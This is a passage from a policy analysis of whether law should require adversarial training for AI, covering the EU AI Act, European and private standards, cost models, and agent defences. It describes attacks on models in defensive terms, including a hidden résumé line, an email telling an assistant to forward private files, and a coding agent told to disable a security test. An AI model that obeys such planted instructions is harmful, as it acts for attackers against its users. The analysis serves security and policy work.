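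The closest thing to a call for requiring adversarial training by name is a survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, in which Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures on the assumption that each was legally required, well executed and competently overseen. One was "state-of-the-art methods such as adversarial training". Many respondents considered it good practice, but several thought it insufficient by itself and said it might need continuous updates. It was not among the eight priority measures, which included only one technical safeguard, input and output filtering. Uuk and colleagues also caution that experts who think a measure would work do not necessarily want governments to adopt it.

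A case for mandating adversarial training has to be pieced together from arguments for broader rules, and it goes roughly as follows. Attacks on AI systems often hurt people who had no say in choosing those systems. Buyers can't tell a robust model from a fragile one, so they pay too little for robustness. Only a company that has the model and its training pipeline can harden it through training. Leading developers already do this, so a rule would mainly bring the others up to their level.

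Published sources support the claims about harm and about who can retrain a model, but their support for the claim about current practice is weaker. The claim about buyers and the conclusion that the law should require adversarial training in particular are reconstructions of what a supporter would say.

### Who bears the harm

Regulation conventionally addresses market failures, according to NAIAC (2023), a paper from the US government's National AI Advisory Committee. One such failure is an externality, which here means harm to people outside the transaction. Comiter gives the example of someone putting a few pieces of tape on a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a green light. A pedestrian at that junction could be hurt without having bought the car or chosen its software. If the manufacturer expects to pay for only part of the damage, it has too little reason to prevent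 the attack.

This argument is stronger for some systems than others. A bank that absorbs the losses when its fraud detector fails already has a good reason to want a robust one. But a chatbot company can have an incentive not to prevent jailbreaks, because the attacker may be a paying customer, the victim is someone else, and other customers may dislike a model that refuses more requests.

Lawsuits could shift some of the cost back to the developer, but a victim would usually have to show that an attack took place and that the developer had been careless. Comiter points out that it is hard to tell whether a model is under attack or just performing badly. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) urged researchers to benchmark attacks and defences, partly to help develop standards of care for machine learning. Until courts have such a standard, the threat of damages is a weak incentive.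 However, a legislature could clarify liability without requiring any particular kind of training.

### What buyers can see

Ordinary product tests do not measure how well a model resists attack, and they can make a hardened model look worse, because hardening often sacrifices some accuracy on unaltered inputs. This happened in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and a buyer who compared their classifiers on unaltered pictures would choose one that attackers can fool far more often. A company that hardens its product could therefore lose sales.

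In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) argue that companies have an incentive to build AI faster than their rivals, while making it safe is costly and difficult. They see this as a collective action problem that needs regulation. A rule that applied to every seller would remove the disadvantage of being the only one to harden its models.

Comiter observes that most police forces lack both the resources to specify an AI system and the market power to demand strong security, whereas the military has that market power. A large buyer can also hire its own testers.

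The case for requiring adversarial training rests mainly on harm to third parties, though buyers' ignorance adds to it. Making sellers publish the results of standard attacks would address that ignorance more directly than telling them how to train their systems. But disclosure would do little to protect pedestrians from self-driving cars, because a well-informed buyer may still prefer a cheaper, less secure car.

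Comiter's plan also contains a tension, because he advises companies to keep datasets and model details secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how robust a system is. He acknowledges a similar conflict over fairness checks and suggests letting a trusted third party do the audits.

### Who can harden the model

The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) argues that policy is likely to work better the more precisely it identifies a harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. For adversarial training, that actor is usually the developer. A hospital that sends images to another company's model, for example, cannot retrain it.

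The case for a legal requirement is stronger when many companies share a model. Comiter warns of "monocultures", in which many companies rely on one supplier's model and a single successful attack works against all of them. By the same logic, hardening that model would protect all of the supplier's customers, including those too small to have security staff.

This establishes who would have to carry out adversarial training, but not that training is the best way to prevent a given harm. The hospital still decides whether a doctor checks the model's output, and that decision may matter more. The argument is also weaker for models that anyone can download. Their developer can harden them before release, but a user with the parameters can train the protection away.

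### What developers already do

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for a survey published in 2020, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The survey predates the wide use of chatbots and covers readiness in general, not adversarial training.

Newer evidence is mostly indirect. Uuk and colleagues chose their 27 measures partly by whether some companies had already implemented a practice that was not yet uniform across industries. In their entry on adversarial training, they cite Google's technical report on its Gemini models. OpenAI also trains models against automated attackers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted ten papers on robustness from the companies it reviewed and described adversarial training as one proposal for achieving it. But papers show only that a company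 is interested in a technique, and its products may not use it. None of this evidence shows how many makers of medical software, drones or face-recognition systems harden their models.

Leading developers already use adversarial training, which shows that it is feasible for companies with large budgets. But if they do so without a legal duty, they must already have some incentive, perhaps from customers or fear of bad publicity, and the market failure is smaller than supporters of a legal requirement assume.

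A supporter could reply that a famous chatbot attracts thousands of people who try to break it and publish the results, while a component inside a border-control gate attracts very few. On that view, the less visible companies need a rule most. Comiter is more critical of industry in general, and cites poor security in internet-connected household devices as evidence that companies neglect the problem without rules or penalties. The comparison is plausible, but he doesn't measure how AI companies behave.

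Even if laggards exist, a rule would bring them up to the leaders' level only if it specified how strong the training must be.

### A narrower mandate

The most defensible mandate would cover only systems that attackers can reach and whose failure could seriously hurt people. Here is an invented example:

"A manufacturer of a system that reads road signs for a driverless car shall state which changes to a sign it assumes an attacker can make, including stickers and paint. It shall train the model against the strongest practical attacks of that kind and have independent testers attack the trained model. It shall repeat this every year and whenever it changes the model."

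The rule's narrow scope partly answers the objection about cost. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that immediate work on robustness would be counterproductive for most companies, but this rule would not apply to most companies. Comiter's questions about ease of attack and likely damage could be used to decide which systems it covers. The rule would cover a model that checks faces at a border, but probably not one that sorts parts inside a closed factory.

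Some uses would be hard to classify as high or low stakes. Comiter lists content filters among the high-risk uses that need compulsory protection, yet in his worked example he treats a successful attack on a filter as no worse than having no filter. Whether a filter counts as high stakes depends on what people would do differently if they knew it was unreliable.

The stated threat model limits the duty to attacks that could really happen. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* recommends that developers show resistance to digital changes if their systems receive digital files, as cloud services for medical images do. It recommends that systems with cameras also be tested against physical attacks. It adds that vendors should not automatically be liable for weaknesses that exist only in theory. Under such a rule, the carmaker could not pass by defending against faint pixel changes while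 ignoring stickers.

A narrow mandate might also cover an AI assistant that reads outside email, because the drafters can at least specify where the attacker's text will appear. Extending the mandate to jailbreaks would be hard without making the threat model so vague that nobody could tell what training the law required.

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* reports that defences tuned to fixed attacks often do worse against adaptive or unfamiliar ones. This is the reason for the duty to repeat the work, and it also means that someone must be able to revise the required attacks quickly.

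Clark and Hadfield offer one way to do that, using commercial drones as their example. The government would set a required outcome, such as a limit on how often attacks succeed, and would make drone companies buy oversight from licensed private regulators. These regulators would compete with one another and could test each model on data reserved for testing. The government's rule would not name a technique, but a private regulator could make adversarial training a condition of approval and update the attacks it must cover without new legislation.

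Private regulators could attract business by being lenient. Clark and Hadfield cite the credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008, and conclude that the scheme needs strong government oversight.

### Whether an imperfect defence should be compulsory

Adversarial training fails to stop many attacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the robustness it provides as limited and finds that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe actions. Some critics conclude that the law should not force companies to pay for it.

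Comiter answers this kind of objection by arguing that security law doesn't demand perfection. Nobody expects a company to stop every conventional cyberattack, and he would likewise require only "reasonable efforts" against attacks on AI. He also compares partial hardening of models to address space layout randomisation, which shuffles where a program sits in a computer's memory. This doesn't remove the program's flaws, but it makes many attacks on them much harder.

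An incomplete defence can still be worth requiring, and its value depends partly on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose hardening lowers the chance that one attempt succeeds from 30% to 6%. For someone who gets a single try at a border gate, with guards watching, the chance of failure rises from 70% to 94%, which may be enough to deter them. Someone who can freely make 20 independent attempts on a chatbot would still have about a 71% chance of at least one success, compared with more than 99% before.

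That favours a mandate for systems where a failed attempt is costly for the attacker or leads to arrest, and counts against one where attackers can retry freely and need to succeed only once. Supporters would also have to ensure that compliance did not lead operators to trust the model more than its test results justify. A carmaker that removed a backup check because its sign reader had passed could make its cars less safe.

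## The case for requiring results or a risk process and leaving the technique open

Most current rules on AI security require developers to deal with adversarial attacks but let them choose the method. The European Union's AI Act is the main binding example, and its supporting technical standards work the same way. A developer may use adversarial training or something else, but must be able to justify the choice.

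### Reasons for not naming a technique

A legislator who wanted to require adversarial training in early 2015 would have had only one practical version, the one-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues had just published. By 2017, Mądry and colleagues had shown that this version could fail against many-step attacks. A manufacturer could have obeyed such a law and still sold a model that was easy to fool. The law would have needed amending within about two years, and legislatures often take longer than that.

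CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a proposed cybersecurity standard from two of Europe's official standards bodies, makes the same point in its introduction. It adds that techniques "cannot be equally mature or available" for every type of system.

A guide from ETSI (2025), a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, describes four invented systems with different security needs: a chatbot application, a fraud detector, a large language-model platform, and a small team's openly available language model. The chatbot's owner should check inputs for injected instructions. The fraud detector needs controls against evasion, poisoning and model theft. The platform's developer has to consider jailbreaks and data extraction, and the small team has to consider how strangers will use its model. Adversarial training might suit the fraud detector well, but the chatbot's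 owner can't use it if another company controls the model.

Naming a technique also affects what inspectors check. An inspector can confirm from a company's records that it ran adversarial training, which is much easier than finding out whether the model resists attack. A company that wants to cut costs will then do the cheapest training that satisfies the inspector.

Supporters of a mandate can answer that the law should also require independent attacks on the trained model, as the narrow rule for road-sign readers sketched earlier does. But those tests would then largely determine whether a model is acceptable. A model that failed them would be unacceptable even if its developer had used adversarial training, and requiring the training for a model that passed without it would achieve little. The best reason to require both is that tests can overstate a model's resistance, for example when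 the testers use a weak attack. The dispute therefore depends partly on how far a regulator can trust the tests.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as biometric identification and screening job applicants. Annex I lists regulated products, such as medical devices, whose AI components can also count as high-risk.

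The official text in the European Commission's *Article 15* treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives an example with no attacker, in which a hospital upgrades its X-ray machine and the new images differ in format from the ones the model learned from.

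Paragraph 5 concerns attacks and contains duties of different kinds:

- The system must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.
- The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".
- Those solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. The paragraph lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

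The duty to be resilient requires a result, but it sets no pass mark and specifies no threat model. The other two duties leave the provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a system or has it developed, and sells it under its own name) to judge the risk and choose measures. On a plain reading, "where appropriate" qualifies the measures, not the resilience, so a provider that chose no defences and then suffered an easy attack could not excuse itself by citing that phrase alone.

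Adversarial training is a way to prevent attacks. It doesn't help a provider detect an attack in progress or respond to one, so a law that named only this technique would be narrower than the current provision.

Chen and colleagues describe a résumé with a hidden line, an example that shows how this paragraph of the Act might work. Suppose a company sells a language model that scores job applications, a use that Annex III covers. The company knows that applicants can write anything in a résumé and have a motive to cheat. It could train the model to ignore instructions in the data, strip out invisible text before the model reads it, or have a recruiter check every unusually high score. A competitor whose system reads only exam grades from a fixed form faces little risk of this attack and could reasonably do less. The Act allows both approaches, whereas a rule requiring adversarial training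 would impose the same measure on both companies.

The wording fits jailbreaks less well, because a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot has permission to use it and so may not be an "unauthorised third party".

Paragraph 3 also requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 of the Act extends the requirement to robustness and cybersecurity. These declarations could help buyers compare systems, but only if every provider measures robustness with the same attacks.

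### When the high-risk duties apply

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates.

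A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If regulators treated adversarial retraining as a significant change, the exemption would give the owner of an old, fragile system a reason not to retrain it.

Some products fall outside Article 15. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to a separate regime, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. Cars were already outside because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval. Those who write the vehicle approval rules must take the AI Act's requirements into account, but Article 15 does not directly bind the maker of a road-sign reader.

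### The largest general-purpose models

Enforcement has already begun for the models behind the leading chatbots and agents. *Article 55* applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. *Recital 114* adds that evaluation should happen especially before a model first goes on the market, and that the testers may be the provider's own staff or independent outsiders.

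This duty to test may lead to adversarial training. The tests are meant to identify and mitigate risks, so a provider that finds a serious jailbreak has to address it, though not necessarily by retraining the model. The duty covers only systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm, so an email with injected instructions that make an assistant leak one person's files would probably not qualify by itself.

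A voluntary code of practice gives more detail in its chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission says concerns only the few providers subject to Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter in 2025 as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these companies to test and secure their models. Article 55 requires a provider that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The company can still choose its method but has to persuade the regulator that it is good enough.

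### A ban that depends on safeguards

The 2026 regulation also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems intended for that purpose and general image generators that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and produce such material as a foreseeable and reproducible result.

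A European Union recital lists safeguards that a provider could use, including cleaning the training data, "refusal training", filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Recitals guide interpretation but impose no duties themselves. Refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It becomes adversarial training only if the developer also searches for attacks that get past the refusals and trains the model on them.

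The list is optional and matters less than the test for whether safeguards are adequate. To pass, they must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned material. The test takes into account foreseeable ways of getting round the safeguards "without significant technical modification". A user who rewords a request makes no technical modification, so a provider whose filter blocks only the obvious wording could break the law. The provider probably does not have to stop someone who downloads an open model from retraining it to remove the safeguards.

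This is the closest these EU rules come to a performance standard for jailbreaks, and it sets no maximum success rate. It is workable partly because the forbidden output is fairly well defined. A tester can usually tell from an image whether the safeguard failed, but it is harder to tell whether an assistant followed the wrong person's instructions.

### The draft European standard

In May 2026, CEN-CENELEC released prEN 18282, the standard intended to give detail to Article 15(5), as a draft for comment. Its catalogue entry in mid-2026 showed that the consultation had begun more than eight months late and gave 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The draft is not yet a harmonised standard. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Companies may still comply in another way, but most will probably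 prefer the presumption.

Only buyers of the draft can read most of it. The free sample contains only the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and part of the definitions. The table of contents lists a clause on adversarial attacks and model evasion, with separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling them, which are the five verbs in Article 15(5). A clause on adversarial testing covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the tests and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Another heading is "Acceptance criteria", and an annex gives examples of measures. The sample does not show whether the clause on prevention or the annex mentions adversarial training.

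According to the introduction, a provider can use alternatives where specific techniques are "not reasonably attainable" if it justifies them in its technical documentation. This suggests that parts of the standard specify techniques, and that a company departing from them has to explain why. If adversarial training turned out to be one of these techniques, it would be a default with an exception, a compromise that supporters of either a mandate or complete freedom could accept.

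According to its scope, the standard provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but it is unlikely to contain pass marks for many kinds of system and attack. The text on acceptance criteria must be short, because the table of contents lists it on the same page as two other kinds of testing and the start of the next clause.

Another difficulty is that the draft's definitions differ in scope. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", but stickers on a road sign or a rewritten prompt can be large, obvious changes. Its definition of model evasion is broader and covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection. A provider that tested only against small changes would satisfy the definition of an adversarial example but miss much of what model evasion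 covers.

### A finished standard with no named technique

ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard. Because it is not a law, its "shall" clauses bind a company only if the company claims to conform to the standard, or if a contract or another rule requires it to.

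One of those clauses requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Taken literally, this is stricter than the AI Act because it omits the Act's qualifier "where appropriate". No known defence withstands every attack, and other parts of the standard allow for some risk to remain after a company has applied its controls. In practice, an assessor can only check whether the company made a serious effort.

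Other clauses require developers and operators to analyse threats, and require developers to have every released model tested as part of a security assessment. A developer that finds a threat it cannot resolve must tell the operator, who must tell the users. The clauses recommend, but do not require, using independent testers and testing again after a major update.

Under the standard, operators should also choose controls according to several considerations, including cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". This is a weakness because a company's risk tolerance reflects the losses it expects to bear itself, not the harm to outsiders. Article 15 of the AI Act is better because it ties the measures to the risks, regardless of what the provider is willing to accept.

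The standard's requirements do not name adversarial training. ETSI's non-binding guide, TR 104 128, suggests ways to meet them. For the clause on withstanding attacks, the guide recommends threat modelling, standard security controls with a test for each, input validation, and recovery plans. It does not include adversarial training among its examples there, though it refers readers to outside catalogues of threats and controls.

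### A certification scheme that names adversarial training

HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' information security, requires those that produce machine-learning models to evaluate whether they need additional measures against evasion and poisoning. Its two examples are adversarial training and randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the model's answers. Companies must document the evaluation, repeat it at least every six months, revisit it after a security incident, and carry out whatever measures they find necessary.

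HITRUST certification is voluntary, though a customer may insist on it. HITRUST's *Key aspects of this assessment and certification at a glance* lists up to 44 requirements specific to AI security, covering 13 threats. A certificate lasts one or two years.

A company can meet the requirement on evasion without ever using adversarial training. It can evaluate the technique, record that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, and repeat the exercise six months later. Under the instructions, assessors mainly examine documents, such as policies and evidence that the company carried out its decisions. One suggested measure is the percentage of the company's models that have gone through the evaluation, and a company could score 100% even if all its models were easy to fool. Box-ticking is therefore a danger with process requirements as well as technique mandates.

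A separate HITRUST requirement partly makes up for this. The company must run security assessments, such as red-teaming, before deploying a new model and at least once a year afterwards, and must treat the risks they uncover. If the red team fools a model easily, the company will find it harder to write that no further measures are needed.

The requirement on evasion applies only to non-generative models, such as fraud detectors and image classifiers. It does not require a company that runs a language-model assistant to consider adversarial training, even though *SecAlign* and similar methods have reduced prompt injection in experiments. HITRUST itself cites a security framework from the data company Snowflake that lists adversarial training as a defence against prompt injection. The narrow scope may have been sensible when the main evidence came from classifiers, but it shows how a rule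 that names a technique can fall behind research on where that technique works.

### Guidance from public bodies

Some public guidance names the technique too. HITRUST's sources include a 2021 publication from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that lists adding adversarial examples to the training data as a security control. The NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues, whose 2025 edition is numbered AI 100-2, recommends adversarial training against evasion but warns that it is resource-intensive and usually reduces accuracy on clean data to some extent. A company could cite the catalogue in good faith to justify either adopting or rejecting the technique.

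Two European national agencies also start from the risk. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, recommended in a paper for the Paris AI summit that deploying an AI system include a dedicated risk analysis to identify appropriate measures. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, devotes a chapter of its cybersecurity guideline to protection against adversarial attacks.

The only texts in the table that clearly name adversarial training are voluntary.

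| Text | Legal force | Main requirement | Names adversarial training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Resilience to attack, with measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding; enforcement began in August 2026 | Adversarial testing of the largest models, and mitigation of systemic risks | No |
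| Ban on sexual deepfakes | Binding since December 2026 | "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards | No; a recital mentions refusal training |
| CEN-CENELEC prEN 18282 | Draft | Measures, tests and acceptance criteria; justified alternatives allowed | Not clear from the public sample |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Systems that "withstand" attacks; threat analysis and testing | No |
| ETSI TR 104 128 | Guidance | Examples of how to meet the ETSI standard | Not among its examples for withstanding attacks |
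| HITRUST | Private certification | A documented evaluation every six months, for non-generative models | Yes, as an example |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Guidance | None; describes attacks and defences | Yes, with its drawbacks |

### Whether a regulator can enforce "appropriate"

Critics of open-ended duties object that nobody can say in advance what would violate them. A guide to Article 15 by Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, separates requirements that allow a yes-or-no answer from those that need a contextual assessment, and puts "strong and appropriate" cybersecurity in the second group. A provider that gets the assessment wrong risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

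A vague requirement can also protect a careless provider. Suppose a traveller wearing specially printed glasses fools a face-recognition gate at a border. The provider's records show that it considered this attack, judged it unlikely and decided to rely on the guards. To impose a fine, the regulator has to prove that the judgement was unreasonable, and the provider can probably find an expert to defend it. Requiring adversarial training would make enforcement easier, even if the technique is mediocre, because the regulator would only have to show that the provider had not done the training.

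The AI Act's drafters meant other documents to supply the detail. Article 15(2), in the European Commission's text, requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways to measure robustness. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the general duty into steps that engineers can follow and inspectors can check. Standards bodies can revise those standards without a parliament amending the law, so the legal duty can stay the same while the techniques change.

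Regulators have enforced this kind of language before. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, requires "appropriate" security measures. In 2020 the UK regulator fined British Airways £20 million under it after attackers stole customers' data. The regulator could point to well-known precautions that the airline neglected, such as multi-factor authentication. A regulator dealing with an evasion attack has much less settled practice to point to, particularly if the target is a language model.

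The supporting standards and guidance have so far arrived late. In the 2026 regulation, the European Union gave this delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties, and warned of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" between member states. The drafters' answer therefore depends heavily on the final text of prEN 18282. If it specifies the attacks, the attacker's knowledge and the results a system must reach, regulators will have definite criteria to enforce, and Article 15 will work much like a performance standard. But if it lets each provider set its own criteria, regulators will mostly be judging the quality of the provider's documentation.

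## The case for putting other defences first

A developer that is free to choose its own defences may decide against adversarial training or postpone it. One argument for this is that most organisations face too few attacks to justify a model that is less accurate on ordinary inputs. Another comes mainly from people who secure AI agents, which are language models that act for a user through tools such as email or a command line. They argue that someone will always find a way to fool the model, so the priority should be to limit what a fooled model can do.

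### When a robust model pays

Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris make the economic argument in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They compare what errors cost an organisation under an ordinary model and under a robust one, using these quantities:

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy on unattacked inputs.
- z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up, so its own accuracy is A − z.
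- p is the share of inputs that are attacks.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error, and cₐ is the cost of an error that an attacker causes.

Their assumptions are generous to the robust model. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. The average cost of errors per input is then:

ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

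robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of error cost the same, that cost cancels out. What remains is 1 − A + Ap for the ordinary model and 1 − A + z for the robust one, so the robust model is cheaper only if

z < A × p

In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. To make no more errors overall, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate, a drop of at most 0.95 percentage points. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 would be attacks. The ordinary model would get all 100 wrong, along with 5% of the other 9,900, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05% accuracy would also make 595 errors. With 92% accuracy it would make 800, even though it would stop 92 of the 100 attacks.

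Raff and colleagues admit that equal costs are unrealistic. When a bank's model approves a loan by mistake, the borrower may return the money or the courts may recover it, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. Keeping the two costs separate in the expressions above gives a more general condition:

z < cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

With the same accuracy and attack rate, the robust model can lose up to 8.7 points and still be the better choice if an error caused by an attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, or almost 48 points if it is a hundred times as harmful. A company that faces rare but ruinous attacks may therefore still want a robust model.

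Other omissions make the robust model look better than it is. The rule ignores the extra cost of training and the attacks that real adversarial training fails to stop. If the robust model got only half of the attacked inputs right, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy at equal costs would fall from 0.95 points to about 0.5, far less than the several points that Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers lost.

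The rule also counts only the costs that the company expects to bear, so a carmaker can apply it correctly and decide against a robust model when society would be better off with one. A regulator could use the same formula with the total harm in place of cₐ.

The attack rate, p, is also uncertain. Raff and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of the model's predictions to set an upper bound on p. If 300 random checks turn up no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that p is below 1%, provided the checkers can recognise an attack. But this measures past attacks, and p can rise quickly once someone publishes a weakness.

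### Which attacks justify the cost

Raff and colleagues sort attacks into four groups by how much they should worry an average company:

- *Realistic* attacks could plausibly succeed, and a robust model would be an important defence. Evasion by an attacker with query-only or partial access belongs here.
- *Solvable* attacks are practical, but other tools deal with them well. The main examples are extracting training data and copying a model through queries. Differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of randomness, limits what an attacker can learn about any one person.
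- *Unrealistic* attacks are unlikely unless the company is negligent. Raff and colleagues put most poisoning here, because a company can attach cryptographic signatures to its labelled data to reveal tampering, and can go back to an earlier copy.
- *Impractical* attacks require so much information that the attacker would probably do something easier. This group covers every attack that needs full access to the model. Someone who has broken into a hospital's computers to alter a scan, for example, could more easily alter the patient's written record.

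These categories rest on the authors' judgement, not on measured attack rates. The last one is the most doubtful, because attackers can get full access to a model without breaking in if its developer has published it or built it into a product.

A case study by Raff and colleagues supports using defences outside the model. A Chinese government tax office used face recognition to check the identity of people submitting invoices. Criminals obtained photographs of other people, animated them with deepfake software so that the faces seemed to respond to the camera, and stole $77 million. Raff and colleagues recommend a stronger check, such as fingerprints, or registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key. Training the face recogniser against small pixel changes would hardly have helped, because the fake showed the right face.

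The antivirus product Cylance is a counterexample. It combined a machine-learning detector with a list of features that marked legitimate files, to prevent false alarms. Outsiders extracted the list from the product and added text from it to malicious files, which Cylance then classified as harmless. Spammers had long used the same trick, padding their messages with innocent words. Raff and colleagues conclude that robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies, since antivirus companies sell their products to home users and anyone can take a copy apart.

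They recommend robust models for governments and their suppliers, which face hostile states with large budgets, and for banks, where a successful attack pays well. They recommend the same for companies whose models many customers build into other products. They advise everyone else to include robustness in their long-term plans, because as companies fix their ordinary security problems, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

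The argument therefore counts against a universal mandate, but not against one limited to the organisations on that list.

### Why prompt injection may be permanent

Some security specialists doubt that training can ever be the main defence for language models. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025.

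SQL injection is an old attack on databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can type something that the database will execute. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

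The criticism covers StruQ and SecAlign, because David C includes training a model to prioritise instructions over data among the methods that try to impose a distinction the technology lacks. This is a prediction based on how current models work, not a proof, but the record so far supports it. Willison (2025) reported in *New prompt injection papers* that researchers in late 2025 got past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them more than 90% of the time.

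David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. Designers should assume that an attacker who can influence the model has direct access to every tool it can use. If they can't accept the worst outcome, they may need to do the job without a language model.

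### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

The inbox assistant described earlier might read a stranger's email containing a planted instruction to forward private files. Several ordinary security measures can prevent the theft even if the model follows the instruction.

The most basic defence is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. An assistant that only summarises email does not need permission to send it. David C passes on a stricter version from a discussion between two programmers, which says that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to forward the user's files, so an assistant would lose that right while reading the stranger's email.

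OpenAI, which trains its models against attacks, still advises businesses to limit what agents can do. Its *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a coding agent that is fixing a bug when it reads a planted instruction to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The repository's rules should block both changes, and the agent should have permission to propose a fix but not to add it to the finished product. The agent may still waste time or suggest something harmful, but a person or another system makes the final decision.

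A sandbox restricts a program to the files and resources that its operator allows. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends that the operating system enforce these limits, because the agent's own software can inspect a command before running it, but not the other programs that the command starts. NVIDIA also says that the agent must never be able to change its own configuration files, because other software may run their contents outside the sandbox. Many sandboxes share the core of the operating system with the rest of the computer, so a flaw in that core can let harmful code escape. Running the agent in a separate virtual machine reduces that risk.

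Restricting outgoing network connections to a short list of approved destinations stops a fooled agent from sending stolen data to an address the attacker chooses. This is less useful when the agent's job involves contacting people. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows email at all, an injected instruction can still make the agent put confidential data into a plausible message.

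The operator can also require the user to approve certain actions, but if the requests come too often, people start approving them without reading them. NVIDIA still recommends a fresh approval for each risky action, since a remembered approval could let an attacker repeat the action later. To keep requests infrequent, it recommends forbidding the most dangerous actions outright, allowing routine work without asking, and requiring approval only for the unexpected cases in between.

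Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) combines these measures into a simple design rule. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

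An instruction planted in an email can make an inbox assistant steal private data if the assistant reads email from anyone, has access to that data, and can message new recipients without the user's approval. Its designer could prevent this by letting it read email only from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or having the user check every message to a new recipient.

The rule is easy to understand and apply, but it depends on what counts as "trusted". A friend whose account has been hacked is still a trusted sender, and Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a message without looking at it. Meta also says the rule doesn't cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer.

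### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, enforces a much finer separation. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request, but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, and send the reminder there.
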